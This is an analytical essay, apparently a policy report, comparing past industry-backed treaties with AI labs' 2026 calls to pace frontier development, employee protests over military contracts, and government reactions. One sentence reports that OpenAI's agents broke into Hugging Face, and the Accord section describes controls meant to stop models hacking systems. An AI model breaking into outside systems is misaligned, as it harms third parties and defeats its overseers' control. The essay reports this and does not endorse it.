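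Industry experts helped design this system and tested it in trial inspections. In June 1991 the American association and its foreign counterparts urged negotiators to extend random inspections to a much wider range of plants around the world. The negotiators agreed only in part, because some developing countries objected and the US government wanted to keep inspectors away from sensitive military sites. So the American industry asked for more inspection than its own government would accept, though wider inspections also suited the industry because the narrower system would have applied mainly to Western plants.

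Companies worried most about trade secrets. At the U.S. Senate's *Chemical Weapons Convention* hearing in April 1997, Kathleen Bailey of Livermore, speaking for herself, described a trial in which inspectors took soil and water from outside rocket-fuel buildings and learned classified information about the fuel by analysing the samples. Fred Webber, the association's president, replied that companies could agree in advance what inspectors would see and that inspectors would be personally liable for leaks. Bailey objected that his answer covered routine visits, while the greater danger came from challenge inspections, which any member country could request. The risk was real, but companies with valuable secrets had studied it and decided the treaty was worth the risk.

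The treaty also made staying out expensive, because members had to restrict trade in certain chemicals with countries that didn't join. The Congressional Record (1997) gives an industry estimate that rejection would cost American companies $600 million a year, about 1% of their chemical exports.

Opponents of the treaty attacked the industry's financial interest in it. The publisher Steve Forbes used the phrase "blood money" at the hearing, and the Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* raised the prospect of more sales to countries like Iran. The Office of Technology Assessment had noted that the treaty might eventually loosen export controls, which gave the industry "a strong incentive" to support it. But a Commerce Department official testified that the treaty wouldn't require looser controls on Iran or Libya. Forbes was more persuasive in arguing that large companies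 can cope with regulation more easily than small ones, but about 90% of the roughly 2,000 plants that had to report needed only a three-page form.

The industry's support surprised senators, as Calvert's theory of biased advisers would predict. *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention* (Remillard, 1997) quotes an industry leader who said that on every visit "the senator acts surprised". The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April by 74 votes to 26 (Disarmament Diplomacy, *US Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Ratification*, 1997). It also helped that a Republican president had signed the treaty, but the industry's support made it much harder to argue that the treaty would ruin American business.

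According to Walker, inspectors had overseen the destruction of more than 43,000 tonnes of chemical agents by late 2010. In 2023 the United States destroyed the last stockpile declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Members can still cheat, as Syria did when it used chemical weapons after joining. The United States also weakened the treaty with a 1998 law that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

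### Microsoft's Digital Geneva Convention

In February 2017 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, proposed a "Digital Geneva Convention". Governments would promise not to launch cyberattacks on civilians, companies or critical infrastructure, and would report software flaws to the makers instead of keeping them to use as weapons. An independent body would investigate attacks and name the states responsible. Technology companies would act as a neutral "digital Switzerland", helping customers defend themselves but never taking part in attacks.

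Microsoft was hardly neutral. Two months earlier the Pentagon had awarded it a technical support contract worth up to $927 million. In 2018 the US Army ordered Microsoft headsets for soldiers, despite objections from some of the company's employees, and Smith promised the armed forces its best technology. None of this broke a promise to protect civilians from cyberattacks, but it gave Russia and China little reason to treat Microsoft as neutral.

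Smith's argument gained support in May 2017, when the WannaCry attack disabled computers around the world, including in British hospitals, by exploiting a Windows flaw that the National Security Agency had known about and kept secret. In November the White House published its rules for deciding which flaws to disclose, but kept the option of withholding some.

No major government took up the treaty. The United States and its allies said existing international law already covered cyberattacks. They were wary of a new treaty because Russia and China wanted one that could justify controls on online speech. United Nations talks on how that law applied had broken down that June.

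Microsoft obtained voluntary pledges instead. In April 2018, 34 companies signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord and promised not to help governments attack innocent citizens or businesses. Google, Apple and Amazon didn't sign. That November, President Macron of France launched the Paris Call, a statement of similar principles for governments and companies. The United States endorsed it only in 2021, and Russia and China didn't endorse it.

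Microsoft's military sales don't seem to have been the main obstacle. The company asked governments to give up useful weapons and offered them little in return. It also risked almost nothing, since fewer attacks on Windows would have been good for business.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

DuPont was the largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, with about a quarter of world production. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In 1975 DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if scientists proved them harmful, then opposed regulation for a decade.

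In 1986 DuPont backed international limits on CFCs. CFCs supplied only about 2% of its revenue, and it expected some regulation anyway. A law that bound only American producers would have shifted business to European ones. Substitutes would cost more, so few customers would buy them unless governments restricted CFCs. DuPont had largely shelved its research on substitutes around 1980, which counts against the suspicion that it had one ready to sell, but it was well placed to develop one.

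The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century and restricted trade with countries that didn't join. In March 1988 three senators asked DuPont to keep its old promise, and it refused. About three weeks later, after a NASA-led panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning, the company announced it would stop making CFCs. Every country has since joined the treaty.

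### What the successful cases had in common

| Organisation | What it stood to lose | Did the rule bind its rivals? | Could others verify compliance? | Was it compensated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons laboratories | Nuclear testing, their main way of proving a weapon | Yes on paper, but Robinson doubted that others would obey | Mostly, above about one kiloton | Yes, with a programme costing $4 billion or more a year |
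| Chemical industry | Trade secrets and the cost of inspections; it had already left the weapons business | Yes, in every member country | Largely, through inspections | No payment, but it kept its export markets |
| Microsoft | Almost nothing | No, the rule would have bound governments | Hard, because attackers can hide who they are | No, but it would have gained from fewer attacks |
| DuPont | About 2% of revenue | Yes, with trade limits on outsiders | Yes, because few companies made CFCs | No payment, but it could sell substitutes |

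In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle argued that regulations often succeed when people with a moral case and people with a financial one want the same thing. He called them Baptists and bootleggers, because both groups supported laws that closed bars on Sundays. The chemical and ozone treaties fit this pattern well. Since all four organisations had selfish motives, motive can't explain why two of the treaties worked and the other proposals didn't. The successful treaties bound foreign competitors, allowed others to check compliance and penalised countries that stayed out. Four cases are too few to prove that these features were decisive, but they give some reason to examine the rule a company supports before its motives.

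The chemical industry met the test of sincerity that matters for AI labs by accepting a binding rule, while openly protecting its profits. Amodei's promise that a coordinated slowdown needn't sacrifice "commercial advantage" looks less suspicious because DuPont and the chemical companies also wanted rules that wouldn't put them behind their competitors.

Self-interest also limited what these organisations would support. The laboratories' enthusiasm for limits depended on their budgets. DuPont refused to go beyond the 1987 treaty until the evidence became overwhelming. The substitutes for CFCs included powerful greenhouse gases, which governments had to agree to limit in 2016.

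An AI lab has much more at stake than the companies that backed successful treaties. The chemical industry had stopped making weapons before it supported the ban, and CFCs were a sideline for DuPont, but frontier models are nearly all that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. Google is somewhat closer to DuPont's position because it has advertising income. Buying the labs' support would also be expensive. USIA (1999), the US government's information agency, reported testimony that the country had spent $28 billion on stockpile stewardship since 1992. Anthropic now takes in more than half that in a quarter.

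The military's position is different too. By 1997 the United States was already destroying its chemical weapons, so the treaty mainly required other countries to do the same. Pacing would require the Pentagon to wait for systems it wants now.

Finally, the chemical and ozone treaties rewarded countries for joining by letting them trade freely with other members. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China while seeking its cooperation on safety, so his plan doesn't offer China the equivalent reward.

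## What has employee dissent changed?

A frontier lab's own staff can judge its sincerity better than outsiders can, because they see the training runs, failed safety tests and internal arguments. They are also expensive to replace. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he came back. He returned within five days. No other staff revolt at a frontier lab has won so much so quickly, but these employees weren't asking for restraint, and many were about to sell shares at an $86 billion company valuation.

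Employees are more believable when they speak against their own financial interest. Labs pay researchers partly in shares that vest, or become fully theirs, after a set period of work, and anyone who resigns before then gives up the unvested shares. OpenAI could once also cancel the vested shares of former employees who wouldn't promise not to criticise it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left in 2024 and now runs AI Futures Project, refused to make that promise even though the shares were, by his account, about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the practice after the news site Vox exposed it that May.

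### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 Google joined Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, partly to help find targets. In spring 2018 about 4,000 employees, nearly 5% of staff at Google's parent company, Alphabet, signed a letter saying Google "should not be in the business of war". They wanted the company to cancel its Maven work and promise never to build warfare technology. About a dozen people resigned.

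That June Google announced it wouldn't renew the contract. A week later it published its AI Principles, which ruled out weapons as well as surveillance that violates international norms. The employees had won the cancellation but only part of the promise they wanted, since the principles allowed other military work. In October Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would comply with the principles.

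The Pentagon continued Maven after losing a supplier. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone analysis. Maven later became the Palantir system that used Claude until 2026.

Google's pledge lasted almost seven years, until the company removed it from its public website in February 2025, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, wrote at the time that democracies should lead in AI development, which is much the same premise officials use to reject a slowdown.

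### Microsoft's Army headsets

Microsoft's staff had less success. In November 2018 the company won a $479 million Army contract to build a combat version of HoloLens, its headset that overlays digital images on what the wearer sees. In February 2019 about 250 employees, roughly 0.2% of the workforce, signed a letter saying they "did not sign up to develop weapons" and asking Microsoft to cancel the contract, stop developing weapons technology and set up an outside ethics board. Some of the headset's engineers had thought they were building a tool for architects and surgeons.

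Satya Nadella replied within days that Microsoft wouldn't withhold technology from institutions that democracies elect. In 2021 the Army agreed to spend up to $21.9 billion on the headsets. But soldiers who tested them complained of headaches and nausea, and in 2025 Microsoft handed the programme to Anduril, a weapons maker.

Protesters at Microsoft had more effect later in 2025, with the help of evidence from the Guardian. They had campaigned for more than a year against the company's work for the Israeli military when the newspaper reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. After the report, Microsoft cut the unit off from some services. According to the Guardian, the unit planned to move the data to Amazon.

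### Protests over Pentagon terms in 2026

In late February 2026, as Anthropic's deadline approached, Google and OpenAI employees began signing an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They urged their leaders to "stand together" and keep refusing to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. The Decoder reported nearly 50 signatures from OpenAI and 175 from Google. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* reported more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google. By 10 March, the total was close to 900. Separately, more than 100 of Google's AI staff asked its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, for the same two limits.

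The signatories understood that the Pentagon could replace one lab that refused, but not all of them at once. OpenAI soon defeated their plan for a joint refusal by making its own agreement with the Pentagon, though the letter still helped produce the backlash that led the company to amend its contract.

Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned on 7 March. She wrote that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". According to The Decoder (2026), OpenAI replied that its contract contained the same red lines Anthropic had demanded.

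Two days later, 37 employees of Google and OpenAI, including Dean, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the supply chain risk designation. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic* reports their argument that Anthropic's two limits were justified and that the government was using its power arbitrarily. They also warned that punishing a leading American lab would damage the country's "industrial and scientific competitiveness". Opponents of a slowdown make the same argument about competitiveness, though it was a sensible one to make in court.

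In April, Google agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal when news of it leaked, and the number later reached about 1,000. Google told staff that it "proudly" works with the US military.

Google's terms were weaker than OpenAI's. The agreement says Google's technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but experts told Nolan that this wording creates no enforceable duty. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, read the contract as requiring Google to remove any safeguard that blocks a lawful use. Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, called it "shameful".

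The tactic that worked in 2018 failed in 2026 partly because fewer people took part. A thousand signatories are about 0.5% of Alphabet's current staff, a tenth of the share that signed the Maven letter. Laura Nolan, a former employee who resigned over Maven, said that Google had since shut down the internal social network and many of the mailing lists that staff had used to organise, and that layoffs had weakened staff further. A DeepMind researcher said many colleagues didn't know about the contract.

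Google's situation had also changed. In 2018 it could drop one small contract with no threat of punishment. By April 2026 OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar terms, and the government had shown with Anthropic how it might punish a company that refused.

The DeepMind researcher added that automation is reducing headcounts across the industry, which makes protest even harder. If that continues, employees will lose leverage as AI takes over more of the research, just when Amodei thinks a slowdown will matter most.

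### A petition about pace

On 28 July 2026, employees of several labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then outrun people's ability to understand or control them, and that society "may need the option to buy time". They argued that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the means to slow everyone together. They therefore asked the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools" that deliberate pacing would require.

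The statement opened with 1,134 signatories and had 1,324 within a week, according to Willison. On the first evening, the researcher Andrew Trask compared the signatures with the number of employees each company had on LinkedIn, in figures that Mowshowitz reproduces:

| Company | Signatories | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
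| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

The Google figure is too high because it counts signatories from across Google, including its cloud business, but divides them by 10,219, a small fraction of Google's workforce. The 199 signatories are about 0.1% of all Alphabet employees. Employees of Meta, which also trains large models, added another 62 signatures on the first day, and none came from xAI.

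Most of these signatures probably don't count as dissent. Amodei signed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language. Anthropic had already called in June for a mechanism that could coordinate a worldwide pause, so its employees who signed were agreeing with their boss. Signing was riskier at Meta, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained the same day that rival labs' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

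The statement's signers also held very different opinions. Dean Ball of OpenAI had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress "much faster than even today's rate". Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought the world might urgently want an indefinite ban on AI development. Drake Thomas of Anthropic put the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at roughly 40%. All three could sign because the statement asked only for tools and left open when anyone should use them. That made the coalition large, but it also made the number of signatures a poor measure of how many employees want a slowdown now.

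Critics objected that the signatories already had the power they were asking for. "They could just stop," wrote Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. A lab in a prisoner's dilemma can reasonably answer that its rivals would continue if it stopped alone. That answer is less convincing from the chief executives and chief scientists on the list, who could at least have offered to stop if the others did.

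Politicians soon used the statement to press the labs for more than its signatories had requested. Congressman Ted Lieu linked it to a proposed "kill switch" bill. In August Senator Bernie Sanders cited it in a letter telling Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg to pause development. Mowshowitz reprints the letter along with promises by all three companies to stop under certain conditions. In September the sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the labs to immediately set up a pacing agreement themselves, in a letter on the New York State Assembly (2026) website.

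### The researcher who left and the one who stayed

Jacob Coxon, who had signed the July statement, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September after four months there. He accused it and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that people building AI really did believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "this is not a marketing stunt". His post drew more than 115 million views.

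Anthropic's shares begin to vest after six months. Coxon left after four, so he gave up all of his. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had criticised that company just as harshly. He also said he was leaving the industry, which probably cost him more than giving up the shares did.

He didn't accuse Anthropic of wrongdoing. He told Axios that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he worried about what pressure would make it do later. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he considers the safety work real but inadequate given the pressure on it. He thinks private companies shouldn't decide alone whether to build this kind of AI.

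Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with much of this and kept the job. Hubinger wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem. Fortune (2026) reports that a second current employee confirmed some of what Coxon had said.

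Hubinger's post may be more useful to outsiders than the resignation. The admission that Anthropic has no plan is hard to dismiss as advertising for a powerful product, especially because it came from the person in charge of the work, two months before the company sold shares to the public. A cynic could much more easily dismiss the warning about extinction as advertising, and that warning was nothing new from Anthropic.

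Coxon and Hubinger are good evidence that fear of AI inside the labs is genuine, but weaker evidence that Anthropic would accept a binding slowdown, since a company can keep racing even when many of its employees are frightened. Amodei published his essay on pacing four days after Coxon resigned. The resignation may have affected the timing, but Anthropic had been moving in that direction since June.

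### Do the same people object to both?

Employee protests have mostly addressed either military uses of AI or the pace of its development, not both. The July statement doesn't mention the military, and neither do at least 64 of the 70 public comments that signatories attached to it, unless remarks about an arms race with China count. The closest comment is from an OpenAI employee who was "deeply wary" of how any government might use such powerful technology. One of the signatories sells Anthropic's products to the public sector.

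Coxon didn't raise Anthropic's defence work in his Axios interview either, but he did question the argument that labs use to sell military AI. He said there was "maybe excessive paranoia of China" inside the labs, which can help to justify pressing ahead.

Some people join both causes. Gizmodo names seven of the 37 employees who signed the March court brief, and four of them (Grant Birkinbine, Leo Gao, Zach Parent and Ian McKenzie) also appear on the copy of the July list that akrolsmir (2026) saved in *Pacing the Frontier*. Only about 4% of staff at the three labs signed in July, so if the two causes were unrelated, one would expect none of the seven to appear, or perhaps one. But seven people are a tiny sample, and some employees may simply be more willing than others to sign things.

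At Google, about 1,000 people signed against the Pentagon deal, but only 199 signed the July statement. Anthropic's staff supplied nearly half of the first July signatures, but they had no need to petition their leaders in February because Amodei had already refused.

Employees who object to a contract are asking for something their employer can do alone and immediately, so it soon becomes clear whether the company will do it. When employees request pacing tools, they are asking the government to act, and their employer can endorse the request without changing anything. OpenAI endorsed the July statement the day it came out, but it didn't take up the February letter, and doing so would have lost it a contract.

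The causes of slowing AI and limiting surveillance can conflict. A lab with a better model than its rivals has more power to insist on use limits, so someone who cares mostly about surveillance might want that lab to move faster.

### Staff who support defence work

Few of the dissenters are pacifists. Reuters' *OpenAI Robotics head resigns after deal with Pentagon* (2026) reports that Kalinowski resigned over the Pentagon agreement but wrote that "AI has an important role in national security". The OpenAI employee who defended the same agreement in a personal essay also had misgivings but thought building safeguards was more useful than staying out. The two disagreed mainly about whether OpenAI had settled the limits before it signed.

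Dylan Moore, who works on robotics at OpenAI, signed the July statement but insisted that the United States keep its edge and not slow down while competitors advance. His position is close to Amodei's. People who hold it see no contradiction between arming a democracy and asking for a slowdown, provided the slowdown binds everyone.

Surveys suggest that such views are common. In 2020 Catherine Aiken, Rebecca Kagan and Michael Page of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published a survey of 160 American AI professionals, most of whom felt positive or neutral about working on projects funded by the Defense Department. A 2021 study of machine learning researchers by Baobao Zhang and colleagues found overwhelming opposition to work on lethal autonomous weapons but much less to work on military logistics. Both surveys are several years old and neither specifically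 sampled the frontier labs, but they help explain why the 2026 protesters defended two specific limits, whereas the Maven letter had condemned the business of war as a whole.

If many employees think this way, the omission of defence work from the July statement suggests that the signatories didn't see military contracts as the obstacle to slowing down. They are the people who know the labs best, and they were worried enough about speed to sign publicly. However, people who object strongly to military work may avoid these companies or leave them quietly, and a statement condemning it would have attracted fewer signatures.

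### What lasted

Employees' most durable gains have been in their right to speak. OpenAI has not gone back to threatening people's vested shares. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for protection from retaliation and an anonymous way to report dangers. California's SB 53 now gives staff at large frontier developers both, at least for catastrophic risks. Companies could accept these changes fairly easily because none of them stops a sale or delays a model. They may still matter a great deal, since a promise to slow down is easier to check if the people running the training can safely report a breach.

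Limits on military work have been less secure. Google was able to delete its weapons pledge because it was only a company policy, and when Google gave up a contract, other suppliers took it. OpenAI's surveillance amendment is harder to undo because it is part of a contract, but the Pentagon can buy from another supplier if it finds the clause inconvenient.

No lab is known to have delayed a model because its staff asked it to. OpenAI paused some training in the summer of 2026, but only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

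Resignations over safety can also make the race worse. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020, partly because they disagreed with its direction, and founded Anthropic. Anthropic has published more about safety than most of its competitors, but it also became a formidable new rival to OpenAI. When Coxon resigned, he objected to the rivalry between the two companies.

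## How have governments and rival labs read the mixed signals?

The Pentagon answered Jacob Coxon's resignation post within two days. On 10 September Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic over Claude, told a defence industry conference that it was easy to get caught up in a "doom loop" about AI taking people's jobs and destroying humanity. Claims Journal's *Top Pentagon Official Rejects Anthropic Researcher's AI Warning* (2026) reports that he attributed the post to "fear of data centers, fear of change".

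Michael didn't accuse anyone of hypocrisy. In the best-known reactions to the labs' warnings, officials and rivals argued about China, regulation and money, and said almost nothing about whether military work makes a lab less believable. Any effect that work had on their views therefore has to be inferred from their actions.

### Officials who rejected a slowdown

Michael thought the free market, cooperation across the industry and talks with the government could deal with the harms Coxon described. His appeal to the free market conflicts with his own record. In a free market, a supplier can refuse a buyer's terms and the buyer can go elsewhere, but when Anthropic refused, Michael wrote the memo that justified excluding it as a threat. In the remarks where he appealed to the free market, he also insisted that the Pentagon must be able to use software "for all lawful purposes, in an unconstrained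 way".

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a better argument on 8 September, the day Coxon resigned, when he said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". Axios also quotes him as saying that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". Bessent wasn't answering Amodei's plan, since he spoke four days before Amodei's essay, which asked for slower progress, not a pause. But his objection would apply to any slowdown large enough to use up the American lead.

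Bessent's argument doesn't depend on whether the labs are sincere. If China won't slow down, a sincere request from Anthropic is as dangerous to grant as an insincere one. A lab could give up every defence contract or refuse more of the Pentagon's demands, and an official who reasons this way would still have no reason to change his answer. Bessent goes too far, though, in claiming that only the race with China matters, because losing control of an American system would matter a great deal whoever was ahead.

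The administration seems to believe the labs about how powerful their models are. In June 2026 it put export controls on Anthropic's models, the same kind of restriction Amodei wants on chips bound for China. Export controls limit who abroad can get a technology but don't stop the developer from building a stronger version, so they suit a government that accepts the labs' claims about military importance and wants to keep the advantage.

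### Trump in September and November

Trump rejected pacing almost at once. Grech recounts that during a visit to Ireland, Trump said it would give China an advantage and blamed the concern on unnamed "negative forces". On 14 September he called the premise a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The Associated Press reported that he also called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax".

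Reuters reported that by early November he was saying "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that he told foreign leaders AI's "bad elements" need careful management but "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

The tone has changed, with little change in policy. Trump's condition in November resembles Amodei's, since Amodei would slow down only as much as the American lead allows. They disagree about whether the government should enforce anything.

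It isn't clear why Trump softened. Many Republican voters thought AI was developing too fast, and midterm elections were approaching. The labs' role as military suppliers is a less likely reason, because OpenAI, Google and xAI were already supplying the Pentagon when he called the danger a hoax.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, four days after the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, Amodei signed a safety agreement with President Trump, who had earlier ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the other signatories as Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN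 #83*), and he ordered federal agencies to use the term the same day.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is two pages long, and one of them holds the signatures. It says that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep the model from hacking into systems in unintended ways
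- an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they find
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The text creates no legal duty, though it says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves.

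None of the four layers limits how fast a company may improve its models or sets terms for military use. The ban on hacking covers only hacking the company didn't intend. A model could therefore break into a foreign network on a defence customer's instructions without breaching the Accord, as long as the lab had agreed to that kind of work.

The Accord is also weaker than the embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan. Its outside auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, which can deal with a bad report in private, so the company may face no public backlash for breaking a promise.

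Anthropic and OpenAI gave up little by signing the Accord, since both had already promised to admit outside evaluators. It may require more of xAI, since Musk had not promised any measures before.

Those involved described the Accord quite differently. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg called it "a start" and said it wasn't meant to be the only thing the companies would ever do. Amodei also told reporters it was only "a start". But David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, interprets Sacks's statement as a claim that the job is done, and sees the Accord as making self-regulation Washington's official response to a run of AI accidents.

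If Basu is right, the Accord may have made a binding slowdown less likely. An official who doesn't want a law can now say the industry has already agreed on what to do. But Amodei could hardly have stayed away, because a chief executive who asks for common safety standards and then refuses to sign some would have been easy to dismiss.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks had made the most pointed attack on the labs' sincerity two weeks earlier. Late on 12 September, hours after Amodei's essay appeared, he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an industry's attempt to shape the rules to suit itself. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes the post along with Sacks's alternative explanation, "an election-season psyop".

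Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026), an editorial in a conservative news outlet that agrees with him, quotes him at greater length. He told the labs to stop pretending that they need "anyone else's permission", that antitrust law must be suspended so that they can "form a cartel", or that they need an approval process that overrides product liability. He added that slowing down would be self-interested rather than generous, because both companies could face enormous lawsuits if their models enabled a damaging cyberattack, and customers want reliable products. After the Hugging Face break-in, he said, it was therefore "simply good business" to trade some power for predictability.

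Together, these two arguments count against a lab whatever it does, so they can't show whether it is sincere. If the lab keeps racing, Sacks concludes that its call for a slowdown was a bid for regulatory capture. If it slows down, he can say that it was only protecting its profits. The first argument is also unfair because a sincere lab in a prisoner's dilemma would keep racing until a rule bound its rivals.

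The market discipline that Sacks describes, which relies on liability, works for ordinary accidents and even for some very large ones, but it does least about the outcomes that frightened Coxon. OpenAI was reportedly raising money in September at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If its agents caused $500 billion of damage, roughly the scale of Amodei's botnet, and courts held it responsible, it could in principle pay, so the fear of lawsuits should make it careful. But OpenAI can't lose more than it is worth, so if the damage came to $10 trillion, it would bear at most 14% of the loss and would have no financial reason to consider the rest. If an accident killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. The economist Steven Shavell described this weakness of liability in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem.

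He is right that legislators should look closely at any approval process a lab proposes. A company with a regulator's approval may be in a stronger position in court, and Anthropic's own draft federal bill would have overridden a lot of state law.

Amodei had anticipated the charge in his essay, writing that Anthropic argues for regulation even when this gets it accused of "hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture", and that it has tried to put "prudence over profit". A lab could say this whether or not it meant it. The better reply is that Anthropic committed itself to embedded evaluators without waiting for a law or for anyone else to agree, which partly meets Sacks's demand, though it didn't commit itself to a slower pace.

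Critics on the right and elsewhere make a different charge, that the warnings are a form of salesmanship. Karpf, who thinks commercial incentives do make AI more dangerous, notes that Anthropic had just had two profitable quarters in a row. He objects to the industry policing itself at all, whether or not Amodei is sincere. That objection applies at least as well to the Accord that the White House published twelve days later.

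### Congress

Members of Congress either were more alarmed than the administration or saw more advantage in sounding alarmed. Berkowitz reports that in mid-September, 51 days before the midterms, legislators were begging House Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session and do something about AI. Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal.

A legislator could cite Anthropic's refusal in February as evidence that the company means what it says, or that it can't be trusted with anything the country depends on. Sanders hardly needed either argument, since the labs' own warnings were enough for his case. Military AI came up mainly in the annual defence bill, so legislators, like the labs' employees, mostly treated it as separate from the question of slowing AI.

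### What the rival labs said and did

The heads of the other three labs answered Amodei within nine hours. By then the Pentagon had moved most of its classified work off Claude, and all three companies had agreements to put their own models on classified networks.

| Who replied | Reply on 12 September (Eastern time) | Agreement for classified networks |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, xAI | 11 a.m.: "Dario is right" | Announced in May, for "lawful operational use" |
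| Altman, OpenAI | 12:30 p.m.: agrees on pacing and will admit evaluators with employee-like access | Signed in February, with surveillance limits added in March |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | 7 p.m.: "the direction is correct", but the details need work | Reached in April, for "any lawful purpose" |

*Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) prints Altman's post in full. Altman wrote that pacing had been "a primary topic of discussions" at OpenAI in recent weeks and promised more detail soon. Neither his post nor Musk's three-word statement mentions the Pentagon.

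There is decent evidence that Altman wasn't just following Amodei. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had already written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI had also paused some of its frontier development after the Hugging Face break-in. But it released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and by the 8th was announcing results from an even more powerful unreleased model.

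Altman's decision not to take OpenAI public in 2026 wasn't a response to Amodei's essay, though Berkowitz's account of the day lists it beside Altman's endorsement. Altman told *Fortune* about the decision the day before the essay appeared. It looks like a costly signal, but the cost is hard to judge because OpenAI was soon reported to be seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, so it didn't have to go without the money.

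Altman and Musk endorsed Amodei's idea on the Saturday, when agreeing with him carried no risk. By the Monday, Trump had attacked the idea and agreeing carried some risk. Grech wrote on 17 September that neither man had defended it since. Five days is a short time, and a company may prefer to lobby a president privately. OpenAI also had more reason than most to be careful, because it had seen what the government did to a supplier that argued with it publicly.

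Google's position is harder to pin down because several people speak for it. Shane Legg was open to slower releases. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan criticised Astra in an essay that, according to 凤凰网科技's summary, also argued that companies can keep building more capable models as long as they design them to stay transparent. This condition is less demanding than Amodei's, and it affects a competitor most. Their argument could still be right. Researchers at a rival lab are well qualified to notice the problem, and readers can check a claim about transparency more easily than a claim about motives.

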